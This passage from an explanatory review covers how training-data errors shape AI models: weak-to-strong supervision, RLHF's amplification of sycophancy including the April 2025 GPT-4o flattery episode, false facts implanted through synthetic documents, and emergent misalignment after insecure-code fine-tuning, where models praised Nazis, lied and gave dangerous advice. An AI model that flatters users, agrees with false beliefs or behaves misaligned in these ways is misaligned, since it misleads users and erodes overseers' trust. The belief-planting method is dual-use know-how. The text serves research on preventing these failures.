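In the essay example, the disagreement is the 4 points of error from handwriting, and $\epsilon$ is 0. More generally, $\epsilon$ is 0 when the student's output equals the average output of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student approaches this condition in one simple regression model. When the condition fails, disagreement does not guarantee that the student has less error than its supervisor, since the student can also disagree by making new mistakes.

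### When the more accurate supervisor teaches worse

A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor won't always get the most accurate model. Suppose a second teacher's marks have a squared error of 3, all of it from rewarding length. The first teacher's marks have an error of 5, but 4 of that comes from handwriting. A model trained on the second teacher's marks ends up with an error of 3, while one trained on the first teacher's marks ends up with 1.

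Li and Cai prove that combining supervisors according to their accuracy can go wrong in the same way, using two supervisors with unrelated errors. The table gives illustrative numbers for their construction.

| | Supervisor's squared error | Part the student inherits | Weight that suits the supervisors' accuracy | Weight that suits the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 9.1 | 0.1 | 11% | 91% |
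| Second supervisor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 89% | 9% |

The weights based on accuracy give the most accurate combined labels, but they leave the student with an inherited error of 0.80, compared with 0.09 for the weights in the last column. Li and Cai can make the ratio between these errors as large as they like by choosing more extreme numbers.

Comparing supervisors' answers can show that they disagree, but not how far each is from the truth. If one teacher favours long essays and another favours short ones, their marks don't show how much credit length deserves. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds that differ only in the correct answers. Each supervisor gives the same answers in both worlds, so the students trained on those answers are also the same. In one world, the first supervisor's student has a squared error of 4.25 and the second's has 8.25, while in the other the figures are swapped.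 A developer could collect unlimited unlabelled examples and train any number of students on them without learning which world is real.

Some verified labels, meaning labels that someone has checked against the concept itself, can settle it. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the outputs of two students, the difference between their average squared errors is

$$\mathbb{E}[(s_1-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(s_2-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[s_1^2]-\mathbb{E}[s_2^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_1-s_2)]$$

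The developer can calculate the first two terms on the right from unlabelled examples alone. Only the last term involves the truth, and the developer can estimate it by multiplying each verified label by the difference between the two students' outputs and averaging the results. With $m$ supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most $m-1$ such averages, however large the student is. Li and Cai show that the extra error from choosing imperfect weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $(m-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of verified labels. A random selection of examples to verify may still miss a rare kind of case, and then it can't correct an error confined to those cases.

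Li and Cai tested their results only on simulated data, so it is unknown how often accuracy is misleading in practice. In one simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they followed a pattern.

### When the student sees a different mix of cases

So far the supervisor and the student have dealt with the same kinds of example. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when the kinds differ. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the data but isn't part of the concept. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a model may learn to tell the animals apart by the background. It then does badly on minority groups such as cows in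 deserts.

Let $\ell$ be the minority's share of the labelled data that trained the supervisor, $u$ its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and $t$ its share of the test data. Liu and colleagues analysed a regression model in which both the supervisor and the student could represent the task perfectly, and the supervisor's errors came from having few, noisy labels. In the simplest case, where the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the part of the error that comes from the spurious correlation is proportional to

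$$(t-\ell)^2\ \text{for the supervisor}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(u-\ell)^2\ \text{for the student}$$

A fitted model's predictions are most reliable near the average of its training data. The student in effect learns how the supervisor behaves on the student's own mix of examples. If that mix is far from the supervisor's training data, the student copies the supervisor's least reliable predictions.

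When the two shares match, $(u-\ell)^2$ is zero, and the researchers prove that the student always improves on its supervisor, given enough data. Their proof also covers models that represent backgrounds similarly, though the gain is smaller. When the shares differ, the student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited data. If the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test, the supervisor's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student still averages out random noise in the supervisor's labels, so it does worse only if the groups look different enough for its larger term to outweigh that benefit.

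A student can therefore do worse with more balanced examples if its supervisor learned from unbalanced data. Liu and colleagues found this on four image datasets, including one where most waterbirds appear over water and another where most cats appear in one kind of setting. Examples that break the pattern made up 5% or less of the original training sets. When supervisors were trained on those sets, students gained most from data that was equally unbalanced, and gained less as the share of these minority examples rose to half. When supervisors were trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the students' data helped.

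Their remedy is to train the student as usual, select the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those. The second round uses a loss that gives less weight to labels the student strongly disagrees with:

$$\frac{1-p^{\,r}}{r}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and $r$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $r$ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary log loss, which is 4.6 when $p$ is 1%. When $r$ is 1, the loss at the same $p$ is only 0.99, so a single wrong label has much less influence.

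The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data mix. The average relative gain over ordinary weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On the three datasets with a clearly defined worst-served group, accuracy for that group rose by 21.1%, 3.8% and 7.7%. The method doesn't require the developer to know which examples belong to the minority. But when the supervisor's data were unbalanced, it worked partly by dropping minority examples, which brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's. It added no new information about minority cases, which the supervisor had rarely seen.

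### Filtering out the bad labels

A developer could also try to keep only the correct labels. Burns and colleagues kept the ones on which the supervisor was most confident, although a supervisor can also be confident in wrong labels. This filtering helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, chose which of the supervisor's labels to train on by using its internal activations instead of its stated confidence. On questions with known answers, they trained a small network to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They applied the network to a different set of questions, kept the labels it rated most likely to be correct, and trained the student on those. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

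| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on unfiltered labels | Trained on filtered labels | Trained on the dataset's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

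On general knowledge, the results of filtering did not differ significantly from those of the dataset's own answers in five of eight pairings of supervisor and student, and were significantly better in one and worse in two. The result in the first row depends heavily on the measure. Under Burns and colleagues' formula, Qwen3-14B would have "recovered" 78% of the gap before any training, because it was already far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured improvement from the student's own starting point. Even by that measure, training on unfiltered labels produced 87% of the improvement that training on the dataset's own answers did.

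The chess result is surprising because a student doesn't normally do better without the right answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's moves in the filtered puzzles with the dataset's official ones, which changed 4.7% of the labels. The student then scored 43.6%, almost as high as before, so most of the advantage came from the filter's choice of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but choosing puzzles of the same difficulty without it didn't help the larger students. Some of the official moves were also poor labels. Stockfish, a leading chess program, often rated the supervisor's "wrong" move above the official one.

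In another experiment, each trained student became the supervisor of a larger one. With filtering, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% on chess, compared with 39.1% without it. Errors need not accumulate from one model to the next if something removes them at each step.

On chess, filtered labels gave the two larger OLMo2 students only about three quarters of the improvement that the official answers did. The method reduces the need for verified labels but still requires correct ones from a similar task, and it worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The filter also uses activations, which human raters don't supply, and the researchers leave noisy human labels to future work.

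### Mistakes that people make

Most of these experiments used another model's mistakes in place of human ones. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compared artificial errors with human ones. It used about 1,800 tweets in which both experts and less expert crowd workers had labeled each word's part of speech. Some versions of the data replaced expert labels at random or according to fixed rates for each category. Others used labels from crowd workers who disagreed with the final answer, and one of these took all of a worker's dissenting labels together to preserve that worker's habits. The researchers then trained a pretrained language model on each version.

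With the artificial errors, the model's true error rate stayed low even when 17.5% of the labels were wrong. With human errors, the model made more mistakes when scored against correct test labels, but it seemed to improve when scored against labels with the same kinds of error, because it had partly learned the workers' mistakes. It also rated many of the wrong labels at least as likely as correct ones, which made its predictions less useful for detecting errors. Chong and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives only limited protection against realistic errors. Their evidence comes from one small dataset and a model far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect today may be quite different.

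More capable models might resist human errors better because they have learned more about the concept, but what they have learned about people might also help them reproduce those errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Their student models had no particular training in predicting small models' answers, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a lot of training in predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong.

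To test the effect of easy imitation, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question. The share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% with the method that rewards a student's confidence in its own answers. The students were as capable as before and the labels were just as accurate, but copying the supervisor was now the easiest thing to learn.

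## How training on human preferences enlarges a bias

In ordinary supervised training, a model learns the average of its labels, so with plenty of data it ends up about as biased as the people who supplied them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can go further, because it trains the language model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to people's choices, rather than to match those choices. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the language model can end up agreeing most of the time, including when the user's belief is false, which is called sycophancy.

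### A slight preference, step by step

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and a developer shows raters pairs of replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. The raters pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which each choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

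Here $r(y)$ is the score, or reward, of reply $y$. Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the better reply 73%. The gap that corresponds to 55% is

$$r(\text{agree})-r(\text{correct})=\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx0.20$$

As with any systematic label error, more comparisons make the estimate of this gap more precise but don't shrink it.

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The best possible solution reweights the starting model's answers:

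$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

The starting model gives reply $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation pressure $\beta$ is higher when the penalty is weaker. With a reward gap of 0.20, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.20\beta}$. The table shows the result for a starting model that agrees 30% of the time, and what would happen if the raters favoured disagreement by the same amount.

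| Optimisation pressure, $\beta$ | Agreement if raters choose it 55% of the time | Agreement if raters choose it 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 0.8% |

At $\beta=10$, the model agrees far more often than the 55% of the time that raters chose agreement. The objective doesn't hold it at 55%, because agreement earns a slightly higher reward and each unit increase in $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45. If raters lean slightly towards correction instead, the same process nearly eliminates sycophancy.

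Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating $N$ replies and keeping the one with the highest score. In this example, best-of-$N$ selection returns a correction only if all $N$ replies are corrections, so the rate of agreement is $1-0.7^N$, or 76% with four replies. The rate would be the same if raters chose agreement only 51% of the time, because selection depends on the order of the scores, not the gap between them.

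These figures assume that all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share another. Real scores vary within each type and overlap between types, which usually weakens the effect and can reverse it.

### How far raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People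 also favoured truthful replies.

A general preference for agreement doesn't show that raters reward sycophancy, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader on samples from three datasets to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. When one reply was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on replies to their own questions. They chose it 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset that collects diverse views from people in five countries.

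The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

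So 55% is a plausible figure for the worked example, but the figure varies with who the raters are, which questions they see and what the developer asks them to judge.

### The amplification theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when replies of the same type can have different scores. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that

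$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. For the proof, the rate after reweighting is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the original rate and putting both terms over $Z$ makes the numerator the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under $\pi_0$.

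If $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting replies, the change is also equal to

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the worked example at $\beta=10$, setting the correcting replies' reward to 0 gives $m_1=7.44$, $m_0=1$ and $Z=2.93$. The agreement rate rises by $0.21\times6.44/2.93$, or 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

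The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues say this effectively eliminates amplification for a model that is confident in its own knowledge. Their claim seems too strong when the pressure is high, because the same preference at $\beta=10$ would raise the rate of agreement from 1% to 7%.

The theorem takes the rewards as given. To connect them to the raters, the researchers assume unlimited preference data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. This removes sampling error and the limits of the model, so any gap that remains must come from the preferences themselves. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, can then create an average reward gap between the two types. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, the gap equals the average of

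$$\ln\frac{P(\text{agree beats correct})}{P(\text{correct beats agree})}$$

over those pairs. When the pressure is low, agreement rises if this average is positive and falls if it is negative.

### Where the conditions fail

The formula averages log-odds, and this average can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because the bad replies' heavy losses outweigh the others' mild wins. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement.

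Above a pressure of only about 0.1, stronger training would increase the bias. The exponential weights favour the highest-scoring replies, which in this example are the better of the agreeing ones. The terrible replies become rarer and soon stop affecting the result.

The trend can also reverse in the other direction, with agreement rising at first and then falling. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing reply scores 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score very highly. If 1% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 32% at $\beta=1$ and then drops to 1.4% at $\beta=2$. A developer who extrapolated from light training would wrongly expect heavier training to increase agreement.

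People's choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. It implies that the log-odds of A beating C are the sum of those for A beating B and B beating C, which real preferences need not obey. The researchers construct a set of four replies for which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement, at 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction. They prove that the reward gap will still favour agreement if the raters' preference is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If the probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed

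$$\frac{0.02}{0.1\times0.9}\approx0.22$$

The worked example's 0.20 falls just short, so the theorem could not guarantee the direction of the gap, although agreement might well rise anyway.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and said they thought so but weren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct any mistake. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

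The agreeing replies had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. A developer who trains on all the prompts would therefore encourage false agreement on those 30–40%.

That share may be too high or too low, because the instructions probably changed more than whether a reply agreed with the user. Replies written to support a user may sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts were also odd tests of factual accuracy, including one about the model's favourite colour.

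The researchers split the prompts by which type of reply had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-$N$ selection to replies from a different language model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the replies, the test mainly shows that a reward gap measured on replies written to instructions also appears in another model's ordinary replies. It doesn't test the link from raters to rewards, which is supported by the mathematical argument.

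Sharma and colleagues found less consistent results with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Best-of-$N$ selection with up to 32 replies made an earlier model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give kinder feedback on work the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. These results are compatible with the theorem, since the reward model rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, and the balance between them could differ between tasks.

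Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a bias growing during training, though it came from an AI judge rather than human raters. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write grading instructions that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. One set rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each set.

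After 10 training steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the models trained to express the opposite values. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%), although the instructions never changed. The researchers had selected values likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that optimisation can enlarge such a bias, but not how large the effect is in commercial chatbots.

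In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The episode fits the idea that training on human preferences can enlarge a bias, though it wasn't a controlled test.

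### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the bias by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

$$r'(y)=r(y)-\lambda\,g(y),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.20 at every level of pressure, which exactly removes the reward gap, so the language model stays at 30% agreement. The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse but does not remove the sycophancy that was already there. The researchers prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the result of ordinary training among all models that agree no more often than the starting one. In principle, it should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model gains from human feedback.

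Using it would be harder, because calculating a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would take too much computation at scale. The researchers instead suggest a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs, which would hold down the average rate of agreement but could let it rise on particular prompts. The developer would also need to know which users' beliefs are false and to detect implied agreement. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, and the language model could learn to exploit them.

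An earlier experiment, which Shapira and colleagues cite, reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. But nobody has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves a model's general quality better than cruder corrections do, and Shapira and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Why raters might favour agreement

A rater may choose a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kind, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the same person writes the question and judges the replies, and they expect independent raters to produce less sycophantic rewards. In Chatbot Arena, people judge replies to their own questions, and they show a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This is consistent with the conjecture but is weak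 evidence for it, because Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in its questions, raters and instructions.

Raters' working conditions could also affect their preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress leads raters to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Some raters may alternate between comparing chatbot replies and moderating violent or abusive content, and some of the comparisons concern self-harm or abuse. The resulting bias would only partly overlap with sycophancy, because it would favour comforting replies even when the user had not stated a belief.

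In their model, if a share $f$ of choices comes from raters under strain, and strain shifts those choices by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$. In one illustration, strain affects 20% of choices and shifts them by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference by 3 points. If raters would otherwise be evenly divided, they now choose the comforting reply 53% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. In the worked example, a gap of that size would raise the rate of the favoured behaviour from 30% to 59% at $\beta=10$.

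Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make similar choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The number of effectively independent raters is then

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1+(200-1)\times0.1}\approx48$$

This makes the average preference harder to estimate, but the expected shift is still $f\delta$, as it is when the raters are independent.

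Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured none of these quantities. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but it requires records that companies keep private. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would instead compare emotional language in replies from three versions of an open model. It would check whether their measures work, but could not show that raters' stress caused any difference.

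### Choices that raters do not recognise

The Bradley–Terry model treats a choice as evidence of a lasting difference in how good two replies seem to people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questioned this with a technique from psychology, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. Fifty paid online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of these choices, Wu used the next page to show them the reply they had rejected, tell them they had selected it and ask why.

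Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had chosen a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The headline figure probably overstates how little people remembered. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, participants gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, without reporting the swap. In 21% their reasons fitted the substituted reply, and in 35.5% the reasons were too vague to match either. The page also showed only one reply, so participants could not compare the two again.

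The experiment shows that people often accept and defend a choice they did not make. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels, or any other share, are wrong, because the swaps happened after the participants had chosen, and an ordinary labelling system would already have stored the original choice. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which is more direct evidence that the labels are unreliable.

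AI judges had a different weakness. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Several accepted it much more often when their first answer had given a choice without reasons, which suggests that they had been checking the statement against their earlier text. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Replacing human raters with these models could therefore introduce sycophancy into the labels.

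In a simulation separate from the human experiment, Wu also flipped choices at random in the HH-RLHF dataset and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy on the usual test fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

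With half the labels flipped, best-of-64 selection was no better than picking a reply at random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted reward model's scores for the selected replies still rose as the number of replies grew, because the highest score is bound to rise when there are more to choose from. A rising reward is therefore not evidence of better replies.

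Random flips weaken every preference, including the one for agreement. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time and a fifth of their choices flip at random, the recorded rate will fall to 53% and the reward gap will shrink from 0.20 to 0.12. The rewards for accuracy shrink too, so random flips don't solve the problem. Unstable choices would add to sycophancy only if the mistakes favoured agreement, which Wu did not test.

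Mistakes concentrated on close decisions may do more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely in close decisions. The evidence comes from the AI judges, which accepted false statements more often when their original preference was weak. The human experiment did not establish whether people do the same.

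## How errors in one part of the data affect behaviour elsewhere

Faulty examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention. A language model uses the same parameters to answer questions about baking, programming and medicine, so training on one subject can alter its answers on the others. How far an error spreads depends on what the faulty examples share with other inputs and whether the training prompt already accounts for the errors.

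### Shared features

Suppose the chance of a harmful reply depends on a score, which rises or falls with the weights of the features in the input. If the model trains with log loss on an input $x$ followed by a harmful reply, each step changes the score of any other input $x'$ by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\;\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability the model already gave to the harmful reply. The dot product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap. If they have no features in common, training on one doesn't change the model's response to the other.

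Suppose that all the bad examples are replies to programming requests. Each of these requests has a feature for code and a general feature present in every request. Nothing in the data shows which feature goes with the harm, so training raises both weights equally. If the log-odds of a harmful reply start at −5 (a 0.7% chance) and training raises them to 3 (95%), each feature supplies half of the rise. A question about gardening has only the general feature, so its log-odds rise from −5 to −1 (27%).

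Real networks have far more features and change them during training, but they show signs of a similar overlap. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. They compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, before and after this training. The activations for unrelated test questions shifted in much the same directions as those for the training questions. The shifts were more alike where the activations overlapped more before training. This correlation doesn't prove that the overlap caused the bad behaviour to spread.

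### False facts from synthetic documents

A false statement in the training data can affect a model's answers to questions that don't mention it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model to see how far the effects spread. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. An AI model turned this into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to predict the text. Their 24 facts ranged from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

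The researchers call a fact's hold on a model "belief depth" and measure it in three ways:

- *Generality*: whether the fact affects related tasks. A model with the cake fact had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: whether the fact survives a challenge. The researchers told models that their training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a text containing the fact, and had another AI model argue against it for four turns.
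- *Internal representation*: whether the model's activations for the false statement resemble those for true ones, according to a simple classifier called a probe.

Most of the facts scored well on the first two measures. Models used them in related tasks, defended them in debate, and gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the documents were in English. A system prompt (a standing instruction given before the user's message) could also make a model apply a false fact, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

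Training implanted the most implausible claims less firmly. A model trained on the false claim about gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter probe also distinguished most of the implanted claims from true statements. It failed on all the invented news dated after the end of the model's original training data, which contained nothing that contradicted this news.

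With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about a fact but greatly increased the fact's effect on answers to related questions. An error that recurs across many kinds of source may therefore affect more of a model's other answers than one that recurs in a single kind, even if both appear equally often.

In one version of the experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and would make a model believe something false. In another, the researchers also listed which details were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When asked, the models readily recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training or absorb the content in spite of it.

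The training objective helps explain this. Learning the false fact helps a model predict the sentences after the warning, which lowers its loss, and this would be true without the warning too. The exception for implausible claims probably reflects what the model had learned earlier. Slocum and colleagues found that models learned facts less firmly when the original model had rated them as less likely. A warning may be enough to stop a model from learning that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, which conflicts with the rest of what it has learned about physics, but a false report about a golfer's career conflicts with very little.

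One instruction did block the false facts completely. The researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, under a prompt telling it to pretend that the false facts were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They attribute this to training changing how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

### Emergent misalignment

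Training can spread a pattern of behaviour in the same way that it spreads a fact. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with replies that contained insecure code. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reported that 20% of answers were misaligned in such ways, rising to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble programming tasks. The two-feature example predicts this pattern, with some harm everywhere and more of it near the original data.

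Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code was identical with and without the legitimate purpose, so the difference must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the bad code without assuming a malicious assistant.

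Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on wrong medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Harmless examples can also cause it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it began to give misaligned answers too, whereas training on popular tastes had no such effect.

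Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, which any narrow dataset might cause, rather than from flaws in the answers.

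### A few hundred bad examples

Some bad examples contribute much more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, September 2026) gave each example in several sets of wrong advice an influence score. Like the last part of the formula above, the score measures overlap, in this case between the direction in which one example changes the model's parameters and the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. To check the scores, the researchers removed examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each selection. The table shows the results for OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice.

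| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

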